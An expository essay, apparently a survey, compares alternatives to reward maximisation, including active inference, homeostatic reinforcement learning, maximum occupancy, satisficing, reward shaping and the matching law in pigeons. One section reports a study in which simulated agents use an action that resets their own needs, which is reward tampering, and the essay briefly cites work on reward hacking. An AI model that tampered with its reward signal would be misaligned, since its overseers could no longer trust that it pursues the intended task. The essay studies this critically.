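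Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an active inference agent chooses the actions that maximise expected reward. They make the preferred probability of each state rise exponentially with its reward, then take the limit as $\beta$ goes to 0, where the agent prefers only the states with the highest reward. The proofs also assume that the task has a fixed number of steps, that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, and that it infers the current state exactly.

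Under these conditions, the standard scheme guarantees the best action only when the agent plans one step ahead. In longer tasks, it scores fixed sequences of actions and does not properly account for how the agent can respond to what happens along the way.

In a simple example, an agent can take a reward of 6 or enter a building where a reward of 10 is equally likely to be on the left or the right. It will see which side as soon as it enters. The plans "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each earn 5 on average, so an agent using the standard scheme takes the 6. An agent that chose a side after entering would get 10.

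A recursive scheme called *sophisticated inference* corrects this. It works back from the last step, assuming that the agent will choose the best action in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this coincides with the backward method of dynamic programming, so the agent earns the highest expected reward over any finite number of steps. When several actions tie, the agent picks one that leaves a wider range of future states open. The maximum occupancy principle makes this tendency the agent's whole aim.

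The published version of sophisticated inference usually only approximates the agent's beliefs, so how much reward it earns in practice depends on how good the approximation is. Planning by comparing many sequences of actions also takes a lot of computation, and Da Costa and colleagues say that scaling active inference to the harder problems that reinforcement learning handles is an open question.

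### Dark rooms, renamed rewards and competing needs

The *dark-room problem* is that an agent acting to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The ambiguity term does not solve it, because an agent that always sees black has perfectly predictable observations.

The philosopher Andy Clark has replied that animals with real biological needs should expect to explore. The formula for risk shows how this could work. Suppose an animal prefers to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1. Staying in a dark room, where it is certain to go hungry, has a risk of 2.3. Foraging with an 80% chance of food has a risk of only 0.04, so the animal leaves the room.

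The reply succeeds because the animal's preferences already include its needs. But one could then object that preferences in active inference are simply rewards under another name. Da Costa and colleagues themselves say that the logarithm of a preferred probability can be interpreted as a reward, and vice versa.

However, an active inference agent uses its preferences differently from a reward maximiser. Suppose it prefers to be in the garden with probability 0.8 and in the house with probability 0.2. A plan that is certain to lead to the garden has a risk of 0.22, while a plan with an 80% chance of the garden has a risk of zero, so the agent chooses the uncertain plan. An agent that used the logarithms of the same probabilities as rewards would choose the certain plan.

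The charge is therefore right about where the agent's goals come from, but not about how it pursues them. This difference disappears in the limit that Da Costa and colleagues use to prove optimality. Ambiguity also distinguishes the theory from ordinary reward maximisation, because an agent can give up reward for information that never improves its position. However, a reward defined over the agent's beliefs might have the same effect.

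Spurrett (2012), in *What is to be Done?*, a commentary on Clark's work, argues that expectations alone do not explain how an animal decides what to do. An animal that expects to explore still has to choose where to forage, and how much foraging to give up to avoid predators or to reproduce. Its time and energy are limited, so it faces the economic problem of comparing their possible uses. Spurrett does not claim that the brain must represent economic quantities explicitly to solve this problem.

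Spurrett cites evidence that some brains represent something similar. In rhesus monkeys, a brain area called LIP combines information about where something is with plans for moving the eyes towards it. On trials that looked identical, the activity of some neurons there varied with how much reward the monkey could expect from each eye movement.

Active inference can answer Spurrett's objection, because expected free energy gives every plan a single score. An animal can compare foraging with hiding by checking which has the lower score. But the scores depend on how much more probable the animal's preferences make being fed than being hungry, and being safe than being in danger. The formula does not determine those probabilities. Evolution and experience would have to set them in an animal, while the modeller usually sets them in a simulation.

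## The view that agents regulate needs, keep options open or settle for enough

Active inference needs evolution, or a modeller, to supply the agent's preferences. Theories of regulation start from something more concrete, the levels of water, energy and warmth at which a body works well. These levels are called *setpoints*, and an action is rewarding if it brings the body closer to them. The idea comes from the cybernetic work on homeostasis, and in 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined it with reinforcement learning.

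### Reward as relief from a need

In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, $h_t$ lists how far each of the animal's needs is from its setpoint at time $t$. The *drive* $D(h_t)$ combines these distances into one number, for example by adding their squares. Reward is the fall in the drive:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Suppose an animal's thirst is 0.8 and its hunger 0.2. A drink that lowers thirst by 0.2 brings a reward of $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$, while a meal that lowers hunger by 0.2 brings only 0.04. Once thirst has fallen to 0.2, the same drink also brings 0.04. The formula explains why water is worth more to a thirsty animal and why each further drink is worth less.

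Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. The proof depends on discounting. Without it, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a rat that took all day to reach water would do as well as one that took a minute. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the return is:

$$G = D(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\left[D(h_1) + \gamma D(h_2) + \gamma^2 D(h_3) + \dots\right]$$

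The animal cannot change $D(h_0)$, so it maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of its future drives. It therefore prefers the shortest way back to its setpoints.

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend this theory to human goals. They start from what they call the "reward paradox", which is that nature, unlike a video game, doesn't award points. An animal that eats an apple gets only a taste, and has to work out what the taste is worth. They propose that people also form setpoints for things like financial security and moral worth. A school student might decide to become a lawyer and then act to reduce the distance to that goal, without comparing the rewards of every possible future.

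In one experiment, people filled a virtual zoo by choosing between offers of lions and elephants. The zoo's earnings depended on whichever animal it had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. People's choices depended about equally on which animal was scarcer and on how many of each were on offer. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance. These results fit the theory, but the payment rule made balance profitable, so someone who cared only about money would also have corrected the imbalance.

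The main difficulty is that animals also consume things they do not need. They keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and they drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. Such findings put older drive theories out of favour. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, as when someone who is full takes another bite of dessert. This is sensible, but the theory then needs a way to tell in advance which behaviour it covers.

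### An agent that could reset its own needs

An agent with a homeostatic reward can never collect more relief than the drive it started with. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this limit protects the reward from tampering, using simulated agents trained by PPO. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It was rewarded for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, giving a starting drive of $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, and grew over time. Some agents could also take an action that set all three needs to zero.

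| Task | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| A second task with a key, a door and a ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Using the reset is reward tampering because it changes the needs from which the reward is calculated. But an agent could still earn more by solving the task than by abandoning it. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent with the reset could always earn at least 1.46 by solving it. In the best plans Metoyer found, the agent used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal. The failure therefore came from the learning rather than the reward specification.

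The trained agents in the first task earned only about 0.7. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in about one in six, and their choices stayed close to random. Metoyer suspects that an agent acting at random already uses the reset often enough to collect nearly all the available relief, and that these frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation.

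The agents showed little sign of being devoted to their own relief, although Metoyer calls the result "wireheading". They used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the training settings, while an agent choosing uniformly at random would use it on 14%. Metoyer's more cautious summary is that the agents failed to learn the task and adjusted their use of the reset to how fast their needs grew.

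In one training setting, agents rewarded only for the goal solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the reward for relief raised this to all 20, but adding the reset as well cut it to 1. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised it only to 3, while a penalty of 0.1 restored it to 20. The experiments used small tasks and a single learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, so they do not show how common the failure would be elsewhere.

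Agents without the reset sometimes got stuck in another way. When needs grew fastest, nine out of ten learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly. This relieved one need while the other two rose, and their average return was −0.94. They too had settled on behaviour that did not maximise reward. In the second task, agents also began dropping and picking up the key, but nearly all stopped.

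### Keeping options open

People usually suppose that animals move about in order to find food. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, suggest the opposite, that animals eat in order to keep moving. Their *maximum occupancy principle* is that an agent tries to follow as wide a variety of paths through actions and states as it can. The value of a state is:

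$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. It is zero when only one outcome is possible and $\ln n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. The first term measures the variety of the agent's actions, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is after each action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. In most of the simulations $\beta$ is zero, so only the variety of actions counts.

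An agent like this can still behave as if it had a goal. Suppose it is about to starve and can either eat or walk away. If it eats, it will have four actions at every later step. If it walks away, it dies, and its only action from then on is "stay". With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, the value $V$ of being alive is $\ln 4 / (1 - 0.9)$, or 13.9, and the value of being dead is 0. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to, so the agent walks away only about four times in a million.

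The calculation uses the same soft maximum that control as inference uses, with every reward set to zero. But a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random habits could not replace the entropy, because without rewards the agent would then do best by acting at random everywhere, even where this might kill it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agents with reward maximisers, to which they added enough random actions to make the two live about equally long:

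- In a building with food in each of four rooms, the occupancy agent roamed through all the rooms and went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food mostly stayed near one source.
- A simulated mouse lured a cat round an obstacle and then ran to the food. The occupancy agent did this about equally often in both directions, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.
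- With a pole balanced on a cart, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while an agent rewarded for staying alive held it nearly still.
- A four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so.

The contrast is partly built into the choice of reward, because a reward of 1 for each step alive gives an agent no reason to prefer many ways of surviving to one. The simulations show that these simple rewards do not produce playful variety, but leave open whether a different reward could.

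In another simulation, the agent controlled a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time when $\beta$ was 0 and almost always when $\beta$ was 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. That label seems too strong, because the agent values the pet's movements only for making its surroundings less predictable, and a randomly rolling ball would do that equally well. Agents with a positive $\beta$ could also linger in a room where random jumps replaced the moves they chose, although more far-sighted agents spent less time there.

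Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the theory tacitly assumes a drive to survive. The simulated agents avoid death only because the simulations model it as a state in which nothing varies. Real death breaks down the boundary between a body and its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that wanted only entropy should find death attractive. One could reply that a decomposing body takes no actions, so death still scores zero when only the variety of actions counts. But this reply requires deciding in advance what counts as the agent and its actions, which is the constraint Kiefer has in mind.

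Kiefer also objects that early comparisons with active inference let the agents see everything, which left them no uncertainty to resolve. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) therefore uses a small grid with food sources in two opposite corners, where the agent can see whether a source has food only when the agent is standing there. The active inference agent had no preference among states except to avoid running out of energy. It chose actions by their expected free energy, with an adjustable amount of randomness.

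The active inference agent settled beside one food source and lived for about 4,900 steps on average when it was least random, but explored widely and lived for about 540 when it was most random. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then compared the occupancy agent with an active inference agent that lived about as long. The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent, and spent 26% of its time standing on a source, compared with 41%.

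The occupancy agent thus explored more over the same lifespan, but exploring is close to what it maximises by definition. An animal that mainly needed to survive would do better to copy the cautious active inference agent. The result also depends on the active inference agent's penalty for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set this penalty at 100, although the agent's specified preferences imply about 1,382. At the higher penalty, it lived longer and explored less. Moreno-Bote helped to develop the maximum occupancy principle, so a comparison by researchers who favour active inference would be useful.

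### Settling for enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people and animals *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Someone looking for a flat, for example, sets an *aspiration level* and stops searching once a flat meets it, without finding out whether a better one exists.

Simon's rule says when to stop, but not what to try while nothing is good enough. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule that covers both cases. The agent picks the option with the highest score:

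$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar{r}_i - S)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on option $i$, $\bar{r}_i$ is its average reward so far and $S$ is the aspiration level. Suppose the rat with two levers has pressed left 80 times and got food on 60% of those presses, and has pressed right 20 times and got food on 40%:

| Aspiration level | Score for left | Score for right | Next press |
|---|---|---|---|
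| 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.02 | Left |
| 0.7 | −0.08 | −0.06 | Right |

With an aspiration level of 0.5, the left lever is good enough and the rat stays with it. At 0.7, neither lever is good enough, and the rat tries the right one because it has less experience of it. Adding $S$ to both scores gives the estimate the rat acts on for each lever, $(1-\rho_i)S + \rho_i \bar{r}_i$, so it treats a lever it has hardly tried as if it would just reach the aspiration level. An agent can therefore use a goal to rank its options even when none of them has met it yet.

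The rat's long-run behaviour depends on the level. At 0.5, it settles on the left lever, as a reward maximiser would. At 0.3, both levers are good enough, so a rat that happens to get food from the right lever early on may never try the left one. At 0.7, it keeps pressing both levers indefinitely. The scores balance when it presses left 75% of the time, which gives it food on 55% of presses.

The model matches a pattern in foraging studies, where animals getting less food than they need tend to prefer variable sources and those getting enough tend to prefer reliable ones. It also predicts that an animal's estimate of a source it has abandoned will drift towards its current aspiration level, so making the animal hungrier should change how it values that source. Shinriki and colleagues have not yet compared the model with behavioural data.

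The difficulty is that the aspiration level comes from outside the model. In simulations with eight options and an unattainable level of 1, the agent never stopped exploring, and it had growing losses relative to always choosing the best option. Lowering the level with experience reduced these losses. But comparison with the best option is a maximiser's measure of success, and lowering the level towards the best result so far makes a satisficer behave more like a maximiser.

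### Survival across generations and goals within a lifetime

Simon also thought that evolution produces organisms that do well enough rather than as well as possible. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon use this idea to separate two kinds of aim. Across generations, the aim is to survive and reproduce. Within a lifetime, an organism has many smaller aims that serve this one. A bacterium, for example, has to find food and keep its temperature, acidity and salt balance within limits. They argue that a single reward describes neither kind of aim well, for different reasons.

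Survival across generations violates completeness, the condition that any two outcomes can be compared. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, in different ways, and there is no fact about which does better. Evolution keeps whatever survives and continues to produce new forms without ranking them on one scale. This lack of a ranking is a good reason not to describe evolution as a reward maximiser. It is a weaker objection to the claim that any agent's goal can be written as a reward, because a grasshopper never has to choose whether to be a grasshopper or grass. Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that evolution has no purposes and so is not an agent.

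For aims within a lifetime, they concede that an animal with several drives could still be maximising a single reward, since Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines drives into one number. They argue that a drive works as a limit to respect, not as a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its average risk below a limit violates independence, just as the taxi firm did with its rule about average lateness. The animal's best policy may be to forage on half of occasions, chosen at random, whereas an agent maximising an ordinary reward never needs to choose at random.

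This argument works only if the limit applies to an average. Overheating once kills an animal, whatever its average temperature, and a reward of 1 for each step alive can express the aim of avoiding that. The argument therefore applies better to an animal that keeps its average risk below a limit than to one that must always stay within lethal limits.

Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. Homeostatic theories derive rewards from setpoints and attribute the setpoints to evolution, but evolution can begin only once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They look for the origin of goals in chemistry, where two processes that would each stop without the other can keep each other going. One process makes catalysts, and the other builds a container that holds them together. They acknowledge that they have not shown how anything similar would work in a brain.

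## Whether the alternatives are reward maximisation in other words

We can describe an animal that keeps warm as maximising a reward for warmth, and an agent that keeps its options open as maximising a reward for open options. If we can describe every agent this way, the supposed alternatives to reward maximisation are only versions of it. We can do so for any agent that chooses without randomness, but in a sense so weak that the description tells us almost nothing about the agent.

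### A reward for whatever the agent does

Any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal for some reward function. If the reward is 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for every other, no policy can get more than 1 per step, and this one gets 1 at every step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a version of this proof that also covers policies that choose among actions at random. In that version, the reward is 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for the rest.

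The rubbish robots missed about one object in six, but missing those objects was optimal under a reward given for exactly the movements they made. A robot that repeatedly drove into a wall would also maximise some reward. Saying that an agent maximises some reward therefore rules out almost no behaviour unless we restrict the reward. The claim that training finds the policy with the highest return is different, because it concerns a particular reward that the designers chose beforehand.

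Random policies are slightly harder to describe as reward maximisation. The rat that settles on pressing the left lever 60% of the time is maximising reward only if both levers give the same reward. But pressing left 10% of the time would then be just as good, so the reward is consistent with the rat's behaviour without explaining it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, faced the same problem when they tried to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, which they called *degeneracy*. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed policy clearly better than others. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also penalised complicated rewards, favouring those that are zero in most states. Neither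 idea is enough alone, because the simplest reward is zero everywhere, and the observed policy can be made clearly better than others just by rewarding each observed action.

### Different rewards with the same best behaviour

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a certain way of changing a reward never changes which policies are best. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is 0 where the task ends. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as:

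$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. When we add up the discounted rewards, each gain cancels the next loss. Only the first loss remains, so the return of every policy from state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$.

In the take-or-wait task, an agent can take 1 now or wait a step and collect 2. Suppose the starting state has a potential of 1, the later state has a potential of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9:

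| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Collect | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Waiting is still worth 0.8 more than taking. But the shaped agent receives its reward for waiting and nothing for collecting, so someone watching it could not tell whether its reward came from collecting the 2 or from waiting.

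The subtraction is essential. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who prepares for a marathon by trying to beat the previous day's time. The runner must also count a slower day as a loss, because otherwise the best plan is to alternate slow and fast days for ever.

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much different kinds of evidence reveal about a reward. We can learn only which action is best from an agent that always takes it, but if an agent merely takes better actions more often, we can also learn how much better they are. If we know that an agent uses a soft maximum with $\beta = 1$ and it waits 69% of the time, we can infer that waiting is worth $\ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8$ more than taking. Shaping leaves this difference unchanged, so even unlimited observations of such an agent would not distinguish the two rewards in the table.

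Two reward functions can give the same expected rewards in one environment and different ones in another. Suppose a robot takes a lift that stops at the first or second floor with equal probability. Taking the lift has an expected reward of 1 if both floors give a reward of 1, and also if the first floor gives 2 and the second gives 0. If the lift starts going only to the second floor, the expected reward is still 1 under the first reward function but falls to 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the state reached, behaviour in the old environment places no limit on the expected reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed. This makes it a problem to use an inferred reward in a new environment, but it also means that changing the environment can help to tell reward functions apart.

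### Which alternatives reduce to a fixed reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning fits the standard theory if the state includes the animal's needs. Keramati and Gutkin showed that seeking relief is equivalent to seeking stability, and their result is an example of reward shaping in which the potential is the negative of the drive.

Simon's satisficer can also maximise a reward. Someone looking for a flat could receive a reward of 1 for taking any flat that meets their aspiration level and 0 for taking any other. With any discounting, the best policy is to take the first flat that is good enough. Simon's idea still has content, because it claims that people ignore differences between acceptable flats.

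An entropy bonus, by contrast, does not reduce to a fixed reward on states and actions. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, and an agent that takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ also gets a bonus of $-\ln \pi(a)$ for taking it. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the bonus is 0.69 for either one. If we made 0.69 a fixed reward for each action, always choosing the first would be as good as choosing at random. With the entropy bonus, choosing each half the time is strictly best, because the bonus for an action shrinks as the agent chooses it more often.

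The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions in this way. It also rewards unpredictable next states. How unpredictable the next state is depends only on the current state and action, so this second term is an ordinary reward.

Expected free energy, the quantity that active inference minimises, also divides into two parts:

$$-G = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\ln C(s) - H[P(o \mid s)]\big] + H[Q(s)]$$

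The first part gives each state a fixed number, the logarithm of its preferred probability minus its ambiguity, so it is an ordinary reward. The rat that moved from a worn sign to a clear one would make the same choice under this reward alone. The second part is the entropy of the states the agent expects to reach. It depends on the whole plan and becomes negligible in the limit that Da Costa and colleagues use to recover reward maximisation.

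Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, make a similar division for observations and show that several theories of choice each keep some of the terms and drop others.

### Goals about how an agent divides its time

*Convex reinforcement learning* is a more general framework that includes goals of this kind. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of its time that an agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. In the standard theory, an agent that maximises average reward maximises a weighted sum of these shares, $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the agent minimise any convex, or bowl-shaped, function $f(d)$. Such functions can express goals like exploring evenly, copying how often an expert visits each place, or keeping a cost within a budget.

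Suppose a robot should divide its time equally between two halls. If it spends a share $x$ of its time in the first, it can minimise $x^2 + (1-x)^2$, which is lowest when $x$ is one half. A fixed reward for each hall gives $r_1 x + r_2(1-x)$, which is a straight line, so the best share is 0 or 1 unless the two rewards are equal, when all shares are equally good. Zahavy and colleagues prove that some convex goals match no fixed reward, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that involves no chance and some convex goals do not.

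The paper shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can still solve these problems if the reward changes between rounds of training. A second algorithm can set each reward to minus the slope of $f$ at the average shares so far. If the robot spends the first round in the first hall, the rewards become −2 for that hall and 0 for the other, so it spends the next round in the other. The average shares are then equal and both rewards are −1. Whenever the robot favours one hall, that hall's reward falls, and each hall's average share approaches one half.

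Reward is only a training tool here, although the paper's title suggests that the results favour reward maximisation. The robot maximises a different reward in each round. None of these rewards expresses the goal, and the robot meets the goal only on average. If the reward has to be a fixed function of state and action, these results count against the claim that every goal can be written as a reward.

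### The complete class theorem

Defenders of active inference have their own argument that one theory includes the rest, based on the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Roughly, the theorem is that every admissible rule is the best one for someone with a particular set of prior beliefs.

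Suppose you can carry an umbrella, carry a leaky one or go without:

| Choice | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky umbrella | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |

The leaky umbrella is inadmissible because the good one is never worse and is better in the rain. Carrying the good umbrella is best if you think the chance of rain is above a quarter, and going without is best if you think it is lower.

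As *On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem, a rule is admissible if and only if it is best for some prior. But a rule that is best for some prior is guaranteed to be admissible only under an extra condition. If the prior gives some states zero probability, a rule can be best for that prior even though another rule does better in those states and equally well in the rest. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves that every admissible rule is best for some prior under some conditions, one of which is that each rule's expected loss varies continuously with the state of the world.

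Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) cite the theorem in *What is value*. They argue that prior beliefs about which states the agent will occupy can specify any optimal policy, so a separate reward is unnecessary. But the same choice can fit many pairs of beliefs and losses. Someone who goes without an umbrella might think the chance of rain is 10% and give getting wet a loss of 4, or think it is 50% and give getting wet a loss of 1.5. The theorem gives no way to decide which description is true of the person. Like the proof that any policy maximises some reward, it allows a theory to describe almost any sensible behaviour after the fact.

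Friston and colleagues argue that reward theories are circular, because behaviour is supposed to maximise value and value is defined as whatever behaviour maximises. The objection is fair if any reward function is allowed. They say active inference avoids the problem because slower processes, such as learning and evolution, shape an agent's prior beliefs. But evolution could shape rewards too, as in Singh and colleagues' simulations.

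According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), the remaining difference is that reward functions are arbitrary, whereas expected free energy can be derived from first principles. The derivation may support the equation's form, but we cannot learn from it whether a given animal prefers food to safety.

### What would make the claim testable

The claim that an agent maximises reward is testable only if the reward is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A reward defined to favour each observed action needs an entry for every state, so it is as long as the policy and doesn't predict behaviour in states that nobody has observed. A reward of 1 for each correctly sorted item is much shorter, and we can use it to predict what a capable robot would do in a building it has never visited.

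Researchers also have to specify the reward before they see the behaviour, which would answer Glukhov's objection about entrepreneurs. When nobody has written the reward down, as with animals, researchers can estimate it from one set of choices and use that estimate to predict another set.

The best evidence comes from changing the reward or the agent's beliefs about it. Suppose the agent in the take-or-wait task learns that waiting no longer leads to the 2. An agent that wanted the 2 should now take the 1, while an agent that gets 0.8 for the act of waiting should keep waiting. Devaluation experiments on animals use this logic, as do experiments that change a language model's beliefs about its grader.

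Changing the size of rewards could also help to distinguish the theories. Doubling every reward should not change what a pure maximiser does. An agent with a fixed entropy bonus should wait more often, 83% of the time instead of 69%, because the rewards have grown relative to the bonus. However, a maximiser that sometimes misjudges values might also make fewer mistakes when rewards are larger, so this test would not be decisive.

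### Reward as notation, and planning without reward

Abel and Ho propose treating reward as a notation for goals. On their account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards combine into values, and values refer to a preference between policies. Two reward functions that give the same preference mean the same thing, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event.

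On this view, notations with the same meaning can differ in how useful they are. Eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for, because choosing a dish is easier than listing restaurants to avoid. A notation should also let an agent combine goals. If a rat knows the best route to each of two pieces of cheese, averaging the routes may take it to neither, so it has to combine the goals first and then plan.

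The proposal helpfully separates the reward numbers from the preference they express, but it is vague about when two rewards mean the same thing. Abel and Ho usually say that a reward's meaning is an ordering of policies, but when they discuss shaping they equate it with the best policy. Two rewards can share a best policy and rank the others differently, so they would mean the same thing under the second definition but not the first. The proposal also leaves open whether the agent represents the preference or an observer attributes it to the agent.

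*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) argues for removing the reward function from planning because a value combines quantities that a planner should keep separate, such as the probability of success and the time it takes. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.53 could mean certain success six steps away or a 53% chance of success now.

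Their agent has a goal function $f_g$, the probability that an action completes the task, and a constraint function $f_c$, the probability that it breaks no constraint. It maximises $\kappa$, the probability of eventually completing the task without breaking a constraint:

$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1-f_g)\, f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa(x') \Big]$$

Their example is a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. Suppose it can dig for honey in two ways. Each fast attempt has a 50% chance of finding honey and a 10% chance of a fatal accident, while each slow one has a 20% chance of finding honey and a 1% chance of a fatal accident. If the badger repeats the same method until it finds honey or dies, its chance of finding honey and surviving is $0.45/(1-0.45)$, about 82%, with fast digging and $0.198/(1-0.792)$, about 95%, with slow digging,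 so it digs slowly.

The agent also records when and where each plan is likely to succeed or fail. It can then combine plans and reuse them when its goals change, for example by adding a trip to a lake when it becomes thirsty. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that reward maximisation conflicts with this flexibility.

But the equation for $\kappa$ has the same form as a Bellman equation, with $f_g f_c$ as the reward and $(1-f_g)f_c$ as a discount that varies with the state and action. Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows such discounts, so this part of the theory is reward maximisation in another notation. The records of successes and failures are a real addition, but they do not change which goals a reward can express, only how the agent plans.

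The agent's treatment of time departs further from reward maximisation. The agent considers speed only when two plans have the same chance of success, so the badger would dig for a year to raise its chance from 95.2% to 95.3%. Strictly putting success before speed breaks the continuity condition, as the manager's refusal to accept any risk of injury did, so no reward can represent this preference exactly.

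## Whether animals and people choose by maximising reward

An experimenter who sets the rules for how an animal earns food can calculate the most it could earn and compare that with what it does earn. In such experiments "reward" usually means the food itself, because nobody can observe what number, if any, the animal's brain assigns to it. The experiments therefore test whether animals earn food at the highest possible rate. This claim is narrower than the claim that animals maximise some kind of reward, and much easier to refute.

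### Pigeons that match

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961). Three hungry pigeons could peck at a red key or a white one. Each key had a *variable-interval schedule*, in which a timer makes food available after an unpredictable delay and the next peck collects it. Herrnstein varied the average delay on each key but kept the combined rate at one reward every 1.5 minutes.

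Each bird's share of pecks on a key closely followed the share of its food that came from that key, and the two never differed by more than about 8%. This relation is the *matching law*:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the numbers of rewards the bird gets from them. If the average delays are 1.8 and 9 minutes, the first key supplies 83% of the food and should get 83% of the pecks.

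The close fit depended on a rule that no peck could earn food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. Without this delay, two birds that got about 66% of their food from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Researchers have since found matching in many species, but *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* notes that animals commonly choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts.

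Herrnstein suggested that the birds did not compare the keys. If a pigeon pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food that key supplies, matching follows.

### When matching loses food

Matching on two interval schedules is not evidence against maximising. Food stays available until the bird collects it, so a bird that occasionally chooses the poorer key can earn more than one that never does. Suppose that on each trial food becomes available with probability 0.06 at one key and 0.02 at the other. Always choosing the first key earns 6 rewards per 100 choices. A bird that randomly chooses the first key 76% of the time satisfies the matching law and earns about 7.8, the most any random chooser can earn.

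The two rules lead to different choices when one option has a *variable-ratio schedule*, in which every response has the same chance of reward. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, gives an example with money. Option A pays with probability 0.03 whenever the subject chooses it. At option B, a reward becomes available with probability 0.02 on each trial and stays available until the subject next chooses B.

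| Rule | What the subject does | Rewards per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Get the highest overall rate | Chooses A twelve times, then B once | 4.55 |
| Take the better chance at each moment | Alternates between A and B | 3.48 |
| Match | Chooses B about 66% of the time, if choosing at random | 3.00 |

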